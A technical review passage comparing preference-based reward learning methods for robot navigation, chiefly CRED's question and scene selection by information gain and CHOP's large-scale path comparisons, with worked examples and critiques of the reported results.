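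Suppose the delivery robot's operator is equally likely to be careful or hurried. The crossing scores 3 higher than the straight path over the road under the careful weights, and 3 lower under the hurried weights. If the operator picks the crossing, the probability of "careful" rises from 50% to 95%. If the gap were only 1 in each direction, that probability would rise to 73%.

This way of learning goes back to Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, who used it for simulated driving. They chose each question by volume removal, which aims to remove as much probability as possible from the set of guesses. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), found a flaw in that rule and used information gain instead, as CRED does:

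information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is the entropy in bits, which for two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The first term measures how unsure the robot is about what the person will answer. The second measures how unsure a person with known weights w would be, averaged over the robot's guesses of w. The difference equals the expected fall in uncertainty about the weights. This form is easier to compute because there are only two possible answers.

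When the gap is 3, the robot gives each answer a 50% chance, so the first term is 1 bit. A careful operator would pick the crossing 95% of the time and a hurried one 5%, so each operator's own uncertainty is about 0.28 bits. The question therefore yields about 0.72 bits. When the gap is 1, each operator's uncertainty is 0.84 bits and the question yields only 0.16 bits.

| Pair of paths | Careful operator picks the first | Hurried operator picks the first | Information gain | Volume removal score |
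|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 50% | 50% | 0 bits | 0.5 |
| Guesses disagree by 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.16 bits | 0.5 |
| Guesses disagree by 3 | 95% | 5% | 0.72 bits | 0.5 |

The volume removal score for two paths is 1 − P(A)² − P(B)², where P(A) and P(B) are the robot's overall probabilities for the two answers. The score is highest when the two probabilities are equal, as they are in all three rows, so a useful question can score the same as a pair of identical paths. Bıyık and colleagues proved that identical paths always get the highest possible score. They concluded that volume removal had worked in practice only because the search tended to stop at some other pair.

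The robot learns little from even an easy question if it can already predict the answer. After the operator has picked the crossing once, asking the same question again would yield only about 0.16 bits of information.

### Why easy questions teach more

Bıyık and colleagues first compared the volume removal and information gain rules on four tasks, using simulated people whose errors followed the Bradley-Terry model. Depending on the task, these people gave an average of 5.1 to 6.0 wrong answers with volume removal and 2.8 to 3.5 with information gain. The robot also learned faster with information gain. Much of the improvement came in the early questions. Letting people answer "about equal" further reduced wrong answers under both rules.

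They then tested both rules with real people. Fifteen answered questions about simulations of driving and of a robot tossing objects into baskets, and twelve answered questions about a real Fetch robot, which has a single arm on a wheeled base. Each person answered 30 questions per experiment, half chosen by information gain and half by volume removal, without knowing which was which. People rated the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. Volume removal also produced several pairs that people couldn't tell apart.

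At the end of the two simulated tasks, people saw one path based on each learned reward and, on average, preferred the path from the reward learned through information gain. Because they judged by their own tastes, this is direct evidence that information gain helped the robot learn what they wanted. However, the study compared information gain with volume removal, not with randomly chosen questions.

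The robot can also use the rule to decide when to stop asking questions. If each question carries a penalty in the same units as the gain, the robot should stop once the penalty for the best remaining question exceeds its gain. With a penalty of 0.2 bits per question, the delivery robot would ask about the crossing once but wouldn't repeat the question.

There is now reason to doubt Bıyık and colleagues' claim that asking the most informative question at each step comes close to the best possible sequence of questions. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) cites a later paper led by Bıyık that found no known guarantee for this rule. The usual proof requires that a question never becomes more useful after other answers have come in, and Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues point out that common rules for choosing reward questions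 don't have this property.

### From guessed weights to two paths

Finding the most informative pair is hard because the program has to choose two whole paths at once. Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 pairs from random actions and picked the best. This is less practical for a long trip, because random turns rarely produce a sensible route. CRED gets its candidates from the guesses themselves:

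1. Draw many weight vectors from the current distribution.
2. Keep a smaller set of vectors that point in very different directions.
3. Plan the best path for each vector in that set.
4. Calculate the information gain for every pair of these paths, and keep the best pair.

The program compares weight vectors by direction because doubling all the weights leaves the best path unchanged. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. If it keeps ten vectors, it has 45 pairs of paths to check.

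Planning the best path for each guess makes disagreement likely, because each path scores highest under its own guess. Two random paths, by contrast, might both be so poor that choosing between them would reveal little about either guess. When the guesses share a best path, though, planning produces nothing useful to compare.

### Searching for a scene

Suppose the delivery robot can take a paved route or a shortcut that is 30 metres shorter, and every metre of length carries a penalty of 0.1. Grass has no penalty under one guess and a penalty of 0.6 per metre under the other. Whether the robot can find out which guess is right depends on how much of the shortcut is grass.

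| Grass on the shortcut | Shortcut's lead if grass costs nothing | Shortcut's lead if grass costs 0.6 per metre | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 3 | 1.8 | 0 bits (same best path) |
| 6 m | 3 | −0.6 | 0.32 bits |
| 10 m | 3 | −3 | 0.72 bits |
| 14 m | 3 | −5.4 | 0.84 bits |

With 2 metres of grass, both guesses lead to the shortcut, so CRED's four steps produce two identical paths. Changing more of the shortcut from paving to grass makes the paths differ, so asking a person to compare them is useful.

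CRED looks for such changes using Bayesian optimisation, a search method for cases where each trial takes a lot of time or computation. The program tries one set of scene settings, runs the four steps in that scene and records the gain of the best pair. It then fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For every untried scene, the model predicts the gain μ, with uncertainty σ. The program next tries the scene with the highest μ + κσ, where a larger κ favours scenes with more uncertain predictions. After a set number of trials, the person sees the best pair in the best scene.

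Some scenes have too many settings for this search to work well. The tabletop task places seven kinds of object on a grid of 16 squares, so describing a layout takes 112 yes-or-no values. Tung and colleagues trained a neural network to compress these layouts into 20 numbers and searched over those instead.

Earlier projects also designed scenes to learn about a reward. Tung and colleagues name *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) as the closest to CRED. It changes the environment so that an expert's demonstrations reveal more, whereas CRED needs only a choice between two paths. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) starts with a reward a person has written and searches for environments where it leads to bad behaviour, so that the person can correct it.

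Invented situations can be confusing or unrealistic. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem in ReQueST, a method that invents behaviour for a person to label as good, unsafe or neutral. An adjustable setting controls how strongly the method favours realistic behaviour. People may not be able to make sense of what they see if the setting is zero, but the search finds few interesting cases if it is too high.

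Besides behaviour the reward is uncertain about, ReQueST invents behaviour that the current reward scores highest, so a person can catch rewards that favour something bad. The delivery robot's mistaken plan over the road would be an example, but CREStE never shows the person that plan. In a simulated navigation task, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state and its agent never entered one, while agents trained by earlier methods failed 75% of the time. Simulated users provided the labels in these tests.

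### Tests with simulated people

Tung and colleagues tested CRED on three tasks with ten simulated people, each with a different set of true weights. They measured how closely the learned reward correlated with the true reward over a grid of feature values. A correlation of 1 means the two rewards differ at most in scale and by a constant offset.

| Task | Features | What the search could change | Final correlation |
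|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Vertical speed, horizontal position | Wind power | 0.998 |
| Carrying coffee across a table | Passing over each object, path length | Object positions | 0.979 |
| Delivery through streets | Path length, share of each terrain | Surfaces along the shortest route | 0.906 |

CRED passed a correlation of 0.95 within 4 questions on Lunar Lander and within 10 on the tabletop task. Tung and colleagues report about 16 questions for navigation, but the final average correlation there was only 0.906, so they presumably mean the point where the curve levelled off. Navigation is harder because the robot has to separate the effects of several terrains.

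One of the two baselines planned with the average of the current guesses and took a random action a quarter of the time. Its correlation levelled off at around 0.6, and it stopped producing informative questions after about 8. This may be because both of its paths came from the same average reward with noise added, so they weren't chosen to distinguish between guesses. The baseline was inspired by the 2017 work of Christiano and colleagues but replaced their neural network with CRED's distribution over weights, so its poor result doesn't show that their full method would fail here. The other baseline chose the most informative pair from a set of random paths, and it also did worse than CRED on all three tasks.

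Both parts of CRED contributed. Removing scene design, or replacing the separate guesses with the average guess, made the method either learn more slowly or end at a lower correlation. CRED also did better than versions that used the same number of random scenes instead of searching for scenes, except in navigation, where random paths in random scenes were competitive.

This exception matters because navigation is the task closest to CREStE's. Tung and colleagues point out that the random paths don't have to reach the goal, so they can cover a wider mix of terrain. A simulated person compares such paths by adding up their features, but a real person may struggle to say which of two aimless routes is better.

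An earlier version of the work, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025), reported a similar pattern after training on one map and testing on others. CRED needed about 15 questions to match the true reward, while random paths needed about 25 and did not always succeed. On unseen grids of brick, gravel, sand and grass, policies learned with CRED earned 0.7% less than the best possible reward, compared with 4.4% less for the closest alternative.

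On real street maps, however, almost every method did well. The shortfall was 0.01% for CRED and 0.33% for random paths. Each half of CRED did worse on its own than random paths, with shortfalls of 1.7% for separate guesses and 3.5% for scene design. These averages are uncertain because results varied widely, but they suggest that neither half is reliably useful without the other.

### The user study

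Tung and colleagues recruited 25 people on a university campus to compare CRED with the average-guess baseline and with random paths in random scenes. Each person used all three methods and answered six questions per task, with the paths drawn as arrows on a simulated scene. In the tabletop task, the robot was supposed to avoid passing over electronics. In the navigation task, it was supposed to avoid asphalt roads, and people also learned that driving over grass might use more energy.

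| Median result | CRED | Random paths and scenes | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation, navigation | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

People found CRED's questions the easiest and the random paths the hardest, which supports the explanation for the exception in simulation. In navigation, CRED's correlation was significantly higher than that of both other methods.

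On the tabletop, CRED's lead over random paths and scenes was not statistically significant, despite the large gap between the medians. Tung and colleagues mention a few outliers and suggest that some people may not have followed the instructions. The test they used gives more weight to larger differences, so a few very bad results can outweigh many moderate gains. For example, if 19 people did moderately better with CRED and 6 did much worse, the difference would not be significant. This could have happened even though CRED's middle results were close together, because up to a quarter of the people could still have had much lower results.

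Tung and colleagues told participants what to prefer so that each learned reward could be compared with a known answer. The study therefore tests only whether CRED can recover an assigned reward. Someone told to avoid asphalt has a clear rule to apply, but an operator without one may be unsure how long a detour is worth taking to avoid grass, or may answer inconsistently.

The instructions, as Tung and colleagues describe them, also left out some details of the assigned rewards. In navigation, the weights before rescaling were −5 for asphalt, −2 for grass, −1 for path length and −0.1 for each of the other two surfaces. People knew that asphalt was bad, but they were not told that it was two and a half times as bad as grass. Six choices between two paths give at most six bits, enough to distinguish only 64 combinations of the five weights. Some of the gap between 0.78 and 1 may therefore come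 from the instructions and the number of questions rather than from how CRED chose the questions.

A correlation of 0.78 is also less impressive than it may look, because it can hide a large error in a smaller weight. The features vary independently over a grid, so the largest weight has the most influence on the correlation. If all five features vary by the same amount, which may not be true in the actual test, a reward that penalises only asphalt has a correlation of 0.91 with the assigned navigation reward. A robot with that reward would take a detour of any length to avoid a metre of asphalt. The tabletop result is stronger, because a reward based only on electronics would reach 0.89 by the same calculation, well below CRED's median of 0.97.

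### Known features and weighted sums

CRED is given the features that might matter and how much of each a path contains. In navigation, the simulator supplies the terrain of every street segment, so the robot never mistakes asphalt for concrete. Kerbs aren't on the list of features, so the robot couldn't learn to avoid them from any number of questions. CREStE, by contrast, has to learn from camera images what distinguishes good ground from bad. This difference is part of why the two systems' results are hard to compare.

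Using a weighted sum also limits which preferences the reward can represent. Suppose people want the delivery robot to stay in the middle of the pavement, and the only relevant feature is its distance from the wall. No weight on that feature makes the middle best, because a positive weight favours the kerb and a negative one favours the wall. An engineer would have to add another feature, such as the distance from the centre line.

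*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) also chooses questions by information gain, but replaces the weighted sum with a flexible curve that can peak in the middle. In one example, a robot plays mini-golf with eight targets of different value. The curve needs only two features, the speed and angle of the shot, while a weighted sum would need a separate feature for every target. But the calculation is practical only with a small number of features.

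Neural networks are harder because their parameters have so many possible settings. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tracks uncertainty along 200 directions in which the network's parameters can change, rather than in every parameter. The method draws 100 versions of the network from this smaller space and uses their predictions to calculate the information gain. After each answer, it updates its estimates along these 200 directions without revisiting old answers, which made it about five times as fast as training five separate networks.

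On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, Zhou and Biyik compared three rules for choosing questions and five ways of tracking uncertainty. Information gain was the only rule whose questions did at least as well as random ones under all five. One of the other rules was disagreement between networks, which Christiano and colleagues had used with mixed results. The labels were mostly computer-generated, and when a crowd of people answered instead, none of the methods predicted their answers well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between the people, since their method is designed to learn what one person wants.

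Most of these networks had two layers of 64 units, making them much smaller than CREStE's reward network, which has half a million parameters. A similar method might let a system like CREStE choose scenes by information gain instead of planning error, but it is unknown whether this would work with camera images of streets.

### Invented scenes and recorded ones

CRED can have people compare paths on a street that doesn't exist, whereas CREStE only collects feedback about places where an expert has driven. CRED also needs no demonstration, because it generates both paths from guessed rewards. At roadworks, its comparisons could show whether people prefer the grass or the edge of the road, which CREStE's rejections don't show.

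But someone has to decide in advance what the search can change. The settings in the navigation tests were surface types, so the search could replace paving with grass but couldn't add a trench or a plank across one. A recorded scene contains whatever was there when the robot drove past, including things nobody thought to list. It also has the shadows, worn paint and faded kerbs that a robot will have to recognise on the street.

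An invented scene may also provide information that makes no difference to the robot's behaviour. Ellis and colleagues criticise information gain because it treats uncertainty about every weight as equally important, even when some weights hardly affect behaviour. If a town has no gravel, learning the exact weight for gravel won't improve any delivery there. CRED could still invent a gravel path because its guesses about that weight differ. A recorded scene from the robot's own streets would at least have realistic terrain.

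Ellis and colleagues instead choose questions whose answers should make the remaining guesses about the reward agree more closely on how the robot should behave where it will work. In one simulated test, a program used questions about one robot arm to learn a reward for where to place a spoon for a patient, then applied that reward to a different arm. Choosing questions this way did better than using information gain on all three measures of how well the reward carried over. With a similar change, CRED could still generate scenes but would select questions by how much they would improve behaviour on real streets.

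Another option, maximum regret, selects two likely guesses where mistaking one for the other would lose the most reward, and the person compares their best paths. For the shortcut with 10 metres of grass, using the wrong guess would reduce the reward by 3 either way. Ellis and colleagues note that this works better than information gain when the aim is to find the best path, but it requires a planner that can find the best path for any reward. CRED already has such a planner for each of its tasks, and Tung and colleagues say their framework could use other selection rules.

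CRED's search takes a lot of computation. If it tried 20 scenes for each question and planned for ten guesses in each, it would need 200 plans and 900 information-gain calculations before it could show the person that question. A plan takes little work on a small street map, but on Lunar Lander each one requires training a policy by reinforcement learning. Because the next question depends on the last answer, the person may have to wait between questions. CREStE plans once per recorded scene before any labelling begins, so the person can work through the scenes without waiting. To speed up CRED, Tung and colleagues suggest testing several scenes in parallel and using faster approximations of the information gain.

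The CRED paper also says the method could supply the first preference data for systems like CREStE. Connecting the two would take some work, since CRED produces a choice between two paths, while CREStE trains on an expert's path and some rejected ones. The simulated scenes would also have to look real enough for CREStE's perception network to process them.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) combines demonstrations with chosen questions more directly. The robot first works out which features it learned well from the demonstrations and which it learned poorly. It keeps what it learned about the first group and discards what it learned about the second, so that choosing questions by information gain targets the poorly learned features. For the delivery robot, hours of driving on straight pavements might teach it how far to stay from walls, leaving the questions for crossings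 and kerbs. In simulation, this method improved the normalised reward by 13% after five questions, compared with using the demonstrations as they were.

The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about. In a study with 12 people, the better starting point and the explanation each improved the learned reward after ten questions, and using both worked best. As in CRED's study, participants were told what to prefer. The robot was also given the correct list of poorly taught features, so the study didn't test what happens when the list is wrong.

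One drawback of the explanations is that when people judge only the distance from a kerb, their answers don't show how much extra travel that distance is worth. In the simulations with one poorly taught feature, the learned reward improved over the first few questions and then got worse. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

Merker and colleagues showed all their questions in simulation, partly because carrying out arbitrary paths on a real robot is unsafe. A safety filter would prevent accidents, but people would then see only acceptable behaviour, and a reward learned from their answers tends to score unacceptable behaviour too high. CRED's arrows and CREStE's drawn paths avoid this problem.

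## CHOP: a million comparisons of alternative robot paths

Like CREStE, CHOP draws alternative paths in recorded scenes, but people compare the paths two at a time instead of marking the unwanted ones. It doesn't search for the most informative question, as CRED does to save a person's time. Seneviratne and colleagues at the University of Maryland collected these comparisons for 187,920 scenes and used them to make three existing navigation models better at avoiding obstacles and people.

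### HALO and its ranked actions

The same group had already learned a navigation reward from a simpler kind of label. In *HALO*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025) had people answer five yes-or-no questions about camera images from recorded drives: whether the robot could turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it was in immediate danger or behaving badly. People could keep the same answers from one image to the next until something important changed, such as a pedestrian coming into view.

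A program took the operator's speed and turning rate as a reference and generated other combinations around it. It then ranked them by how close they were to the reference, with adjustments for the person's answers, so nobody compared two actions directly. The reward network learned from these rankings through the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the options, then the best of those left, and so on. If three actions have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a 67% chance of being chosen from all three, and the second then has a 73% chance of being chosen from the remaining two, so the full order has a probability of 49%.

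The danger question asked people to judge whether the robot's behaviour was bad in itself, which a comparison can't show. When a person answered yes, the program replaced the operator's action with a safer reference, usually slower and with a sharp turn. Because the existing recordings contained almost only good driving, the team also recorded about 100 short drives that would have ended in a collision or other unsafe behaviour if they had continued.

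It is less clear how the danger answer affected the rankings. The published formula multiplies all the scores in a dangerous scene by a negative number, which would reverse their order and put the safer action last. But according to the text, the reference action always ranks first.

Seneviratne and colleagues tested HALO on a wheeled Clearpath Husky robot in three settings, with ten runs in each. A policy trained on the learned reward reached the goal in 25 of 30 runs, while one trained in the same way on a hand-written reward reached it in 6. But a different training algorithm with the same learned reward succeeded in only 9 runs, and a conventional planner that used the reward as an extra cost term succeeded in 18. The robot also sometimes steered around an obstacle and then turned back into it once it left the camera's view.

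### Four paths in each scene

CHOP's scenes come from SCAND, a set of recordings of people driving wheeled and legged robots around the University of Texas campus by remote control. Each scene has four paths. One is the short path the robot actually took, and two are copies of it rotated clockwise and anticlockwise by random angles. For the fourth, a person says whether the robot should keep further left, further right, or neither, and the program draws a longer or shorter path based on that answer.

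Unlike CREStE's alternatives, CHOP's don't all end at the expert's goal. Turning a five-metre path by 20 degrees moves its end about 1.7 metres. The person comparing two paths therefore has to weigh safety against progress towards the goal, both of which are in the instructions. The shorter paths are useful because the person can choose one to show that the robot should hold back when someone is about to walk in front of it.

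The fourth path also adds a person's judgement before the comparisons begin. If the operator drove too close to a wall, the two turned copies might miss the best correction, but a person can ask for a path further from the wall. This may make the comparisons easier to predict, because people can use the same preference to create the path and to judge it.

Each scene has four paths, which make six pairs, so the 187,920 scenes contain 751,680 paths and 1,127,520 pairs. Eight people labelled the scenes, with two working independently on each one. If both judged every pair, each person gave about 282,000 answers on average.

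CHOP has no rule for picking out useful scenes. Its 124 recordings average about 1,500 scenes each, so many neighbouring scenes must look almost the same. A scene in an empty corridor gets as many comparisons as one in a crowd. But CHOP's labels don't depend on the current reward's mistakes. CREStE skips a scene when its plan matches the expert's for the wrong reason, whereas CHOP can still collect a comparison there that corrects the reward.

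### Agreement between annotators

The two people who labelled a scene agreed on 79.3% of their answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These two figures imply a chance agreement of about 26%. If there were only two possible answers, each used about half the time, chance agreement would be 50% and the same observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.59. The five annotators in *GREP* (2026), a project on judging computer-generated rooms, had two possible answers. They agreed 84.0% of the time, more often than CHOP's annotators, but their kappa was lower, at 0.677.

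CHOP's annotators could choose either path, answer "both bad", or answer "no preference". A chance agreement of 26% is consistent with annotators using these four answers almost equally often. If the rates were similar across annotators, and the agreement figures cover all four answers, then at least a third of the answers were "both bad" or "no preference".

Seneviratne and colleagues left both kinds of answer out of training. The total of 1,127,520 is exactly six pairs for every scene, so it appears to include the pairs they dropped. On this estimate, they trained the reward on at most about 750,000 comparisons. That is still a very large number, but the headline figure of over 1.1 million describes the amount of labelling better than the amount of training data.

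Such a high share of undecided answers would not be unusual. In *EZCAM* (2026), a project that teaches robots to take photographs, 37 people compared pairs of camera views. Of their 2,220 answers, 28% were undecided (462 "similar" and 149 "cannot judge"). When people did choose, they agreed with the system's score 88% of the time. Those agreements make up 64% of all answers.

The annotators also gave different answers for about one pair in five, and the CHOP paper doesn't explain which answer training used.

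### What dropping "both bad" loses

In CHOP, only a "both bad" answer marks a path as unacceptable. Suppose the delivery robot has four paths at the kerb. The recorded path and the guided path both use the crossing, and a person finds them equally good. The two turned copies both run off the kerb. The person would give the following six answers.

| Pair | Answer | Used in training? |
|---|---|---|
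| Recorded and guided | No preference | No |
| Recorded and left copy | Recorded | Yes |
| Recorded and right copy | Recorded | Yes |
| Guided and left copy | Guided | Yes |
| Guided and right copy | Guided | Yes |
| Left copy and right copy | Both bad | No |

The four remaining answers would be the same if the turned copies were harmless but slightly less direct. Training does not use the answer that would distinguish these cases. In CREStE, by contrast, the person would have marked both copies as unwanted, although its training objective also turns those marks into relative rankings.

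Offering "both bad" as an answer also sacrifices some of the main advantage of comparisons, their ability to rank two bad paths. At the roadworks, an annotator who dislikes both the grass and the edge of the road can choose "both bad", and the pair then adds nothing to the reward's training. Some annotators may still have chosen the less bad path, so a win could mean different things for different annotators.

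If people answer consistently and at least two paths in a scene are bad, the dropped answers are enough to sort the paths into acceptable and rejected ones, because every bad path appears in at least one "both bad" pair. A team with the full answers could then train one reward on rejections and another on comparisons, using the same people, scenes and paths. CREStE's street trials did not test the two approaches against each other this way.

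### Imitating the path with the most wins

The simpler of CHOP's two methods, CHOP-SFT, turns the comparisons back into demonstrations. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the right answer. For every scene, the program counts how many comparisons each path won and takes the winner as the example to imitate. The loss is the squared distance between the path the model predicts and the winning path:

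loss = ‖predicted path − winning path‖²

If paths tie, the guided path takes priority, followed by the recorded one. In the kerb example, the recorded and guided paths have two wins each, so the model would learn to imitate the guided path. That does no harm there, but if all four paths are bad and the annotators say so for every pair, all four tie at zero wins, and the published rule picks the guided path as the example of good driving. The paper mentions no exception for such scenes.

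Imitation also discards most of the information in people's comparisons. The model learns which path people preferred, but not whether the second-best path was nearly as good or ran into a wall. Squared distance penalises errors equally in every direction. If the preferred path passes half a metre from a kerb, the model receives the same penalty for drifting 40 centimetres towards the kerb as towards the middle of the pavement.

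### Learning a reward and training on it

The other method, CHOP-RFT, keeps the individual comparisons. A network learns to score a path in a camera image, using the Bradley-Terry loss on every pair where a person chose a winner. It processes the image with DINOv3, the successor to the vision model behind CREStE's map, and keeps that model's parameters fixed. For each point on the path, the network selects a few places in the image to process. It then combines the results for all the points into a single score. Unlike CREStE, which scores squares of ground on a map, CHOP scores the whole path without building a map.

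The navigation model then learns to produce paths with high scores. The loss, leaving out a term that has no effect on training, is

loss = −R(image, new path) + β × d(new path, original path)

where R is the learned reward and the original path is what the model would have predicted before this training. The distance d is half the average squared distance between matching points on the two paths, and β sets how heavily the model pays for leaving its old behaviour.

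For example, suppose that moving the whole path sideways, away from a wall, raises the reward by 1 for every metre. Moving it x metres changes the loss by −x + βx²/2, which is lowest at x = 1/β. The path therefore moves half a metre with β = 2 and a quarter of a metre with β = 4. The penalty grows with the square of the distance, and this limits how far the path moves. The limit is useful because the reward network was trained on only four kinds of path, and its scores for very different ones may be meaningless.

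The robot doesn't have to practise, because the reward is a neural network. The program can calculate how moving each point on the path would change the score, then adjust the navigation model to raise it. After training, the robot no longer needs the reward network, whereas CREStE's robot uses its reward continuously.

CHOP's reward network does not receive the goal as an input. Suppose the delivery robot can go straight along the pavement or turn left onto the crossing, and both paths are clear. The better path depends on where the delivery is going, but each path gets the same reward whatever the destination. In CHOP-RFT, only the penalty for leaving the original path carries information about the goal, because the original model used the goal to produce that path. CHOP-SFT avoids this problem because the navigation model receives the goal as an input while it learns to imitate the winning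 path.

### How well the reward predicts people's choices

The reward ranked the preferred path higher in 87.7% of pairs in the validation data and 83.0% of pairs in separate test recordings. Part of the drop is expected, because the team used the validation data to choose the network's design and when to stop training, and selecting the network with the best validation score makes that score slightly too optimistic.

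A version that examined the whole image for every point, instead of a few places, reached 84.6% on the validation data. The other versions were all within half a percentage point of the best one. Each result comes from a single training run, so these small differences mean little.

The reward's 83.0% accuracy isn't directly comparable with the annotators' 79.3% agreement, so it doesn't show that the reward predicts a person's answers better than a second person does. The reward has to predict only which of two paths won, while the annotators' figure probably also covers pairs where one of them said "both bad" or "no preference", which are harder to match. A fair comparison would use the annotators' agreement on decided pairs alone.

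### Tests on recorded scenes

Seneviratne and colleagues applied both methods to three models that predict a path from camera images and a goal. GNM and ViNT are general navigation models trained on data from many robots, and OmniVLA is a larger model that also accepts instructions in words. Each model's baseline was the same model trained further on the path the robot actually took. CHOP-SFT used the same scenes as the baseline and changed only the path the model learned to imitate, so any difference in results comes from the human labels or from the alternative paths they made available.

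On 25 test recordings, the team counted near-collisions, defined as predicted paths that passed closer to an obstacle than the robot's width.

| Model | Trained on recorded paths | CHOP-SFT | CHOP-RFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 5,529 | 2,219 | 2,156 |
| ViNT | 5,192 | 3,848 | 3,497 |
| OmniVLA | 2,453 | 897 | 845 |

Averaged over the three models, near-collisions fell by 49.7% with CHOP-SFT and 53.1% with CHOP-RFT. Most of the benefit therefore came from giving the models a better path to imitate. Total near-collisions across the three models were only 7% lower with a learned reward than with imitation.

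The reward helped ViNT more on another measure, the average distance between its predicted paths and the paths people preferred. That distance was 1.32 metres after CHOP-SFT and 0.89 metres after CHOP-RFT. This is good evidence that the reward captured something useful, because CHOP-SFT trains directly to reduce that distance and CHOP-RFT doesn't. For GNM and OmniVLA, the distances after the two methods were within a centimetre of each other.

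A laser scanner on the recorded robot measured the distances to obstacles. It scans in a flat plane, so it would normally miss a kerb or a change from pavement to grass, which caused many of the interventions in CREStE's trials. A program could also have used those scans to pick the path with the most clearance in every scene, without human labels. The study doesn't include a model trained on paths chosen that way. It would be a demanding baseline, and the comparison would show how much people's judgement adds beyond distance to obstacles.

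### The robot trials

The team then ran the models on a Ghost Robotics Vision60, a four-legged robot, with no separate system to avoid obstacles. They used three indoor settings. In an open area, a pedestrian blocked the direct route. In a corridor with glass walls and pillars, people approached from either side. In a narrow passage between desks, two people approached one after the other. Each version of each model made five runs in each setting, 135 in total.

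| Model and training | Runs that reached the goal | Collisions or interventions per run |
|---|---|---|
| GNM, recorded paths | 3 of 15 | 1.20 |
| GNM, CHOP-SFT | 8 of 15 | 0.53 |
| GNM, CHOP-RFT | 9 of 15 | 0.50 |
| ViNT, recorded paths | 2 of 15 | 0.93 |
| ViNT, CHOP-SFT | 3 of 15 | 1.00 |
| ViNT, CHOP-RFT | 4 of 15 | 0 |
| OmniVLA, recorded paths | 4 of 15 | 0.73 |
| OmniVLA, CHOP-SFT | 11 of 15 | 0.07 |
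| OmniVLA, CHOP-RFT | 12 of 15 | 0.13 |

In total, the robot reached the goal in 9 of 45 runs after training on recorded paths, 22 after CHOP-SFT and 25 after CHOP-RFT. Seneviratne and colleagues report these gains as increases of 28.9 and 35.6 percentage points. If the runs were independent, chance would rarely produce a gap as large as 9 to 22. The further gain from 22 to 25 could easily be due to chance.

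Results for a single setting are much less certain. A model that fails all five runs might still have a true success rate of up to about 45%. The gains were also uneven. Eight of the 13 extra successes with CHOP-SFT came from GNM and OmniVLA in the passage between the desks.

ViNT's results are the most mixed. With CHOP-SFT, its collisions and interventions fell from 1.0 to 0 per run in the open area, but rose from 1.0 to 1.8 in the corridor and from 0.8 to 1.2 between the desks. The reported average reduction of 46.4% combines falls of 56% for GNM and 91% for OmniVLA with a 7% rise for ViNT. ViNT also improved least in near-collisions on the recorded scenes, so the weakness may lie in the model or in how it adapts to new training.

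CHOP-RFT removed all of ViNT's collisions and interventions, but the robot still failed to reach the goal in 11 of 15 runs. A reward that doesn't take the goal as input could cause this, because it favours safe paths whether or not they lead to the goal. This can't be the whole explanation, since ViNT reached the goal even less often with the other two kinds of training.

Two published figures for CHOP-RFT look wrong. In the open area, OmniVLA reached the goal in two of its five runs, but its average path completion is listed as 0.20. Two nearly complete runs should bring the average to about 0.40 even if the robot made no progress in the other three. The 0.20 matches the collision rate printed next to it, so it may be a copying error. It is also included in the reported 42.9% average improvement in path completion. Replacing it with 0.40 would raise that improvement to about 47%, so the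 error probably makes the method look slightly worse than it was.

The other figure is GNM's rate of 1.10 collisions or interventions per run in the corridor. Five runs can't average 1.10 events, because that would take five and a half events, so either the rate or the number of runs is wrong. Changing the rate to 1.0 or 1.2 would hardly affect the published 80.1% overall reduction in collisions.

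## How many labels each method needs

Among CREStE, CRED and CHOP, the number of labels used ranged from six answers per task in CRED's user study to more than a million pairs of paths in CHOP.

| | CREStE | CRED | CHOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | A mark on one path, acceptable or unwanted | A choice between two paths | A choice between two paths, "both bad" or "no preference" |
| Labels used | 1,200 to 1,800 rejected paths | 6 choices per person and task | Up to 1,127,520 pairs |
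| Choice of scenes | Recorded scenes where the planned path strayed from the expert's | Simulated scenes designed for information gain | 187,920 recorded scenes, with no rule for picking useful ones |
| Learned reward | Network with 0.5 million parameters, on top of a frozen perception network | Weighted sum with 4 or 5 weights | Network that scores a path in a camera image, on top of the frozen DINOv3 model |
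| Main measure | Interventions on real streets | Correlation with an assigned reward | Near-collisions in recorded scenes |

### Why the counts don't rank the methods

The methods differ in how much they must learn from labels. CRED's simulator supplies every feature that matters, so CRED uses its six answers only to learn four weights in the tabletop task or five in navigation. Only the ratios between the weights affect which path is best, so there are three or four numbers to learn.

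CREStE's labels help train a much larger reward function, but that function also learns from three hours of expert driving, and its input already separates many kinds of ground. CHOP's network has to learn from comparisons what a good path looks like in a camera image. CHOP then uses the resulting reward to adjust entire navigation models that had already learned to navigate from other data.

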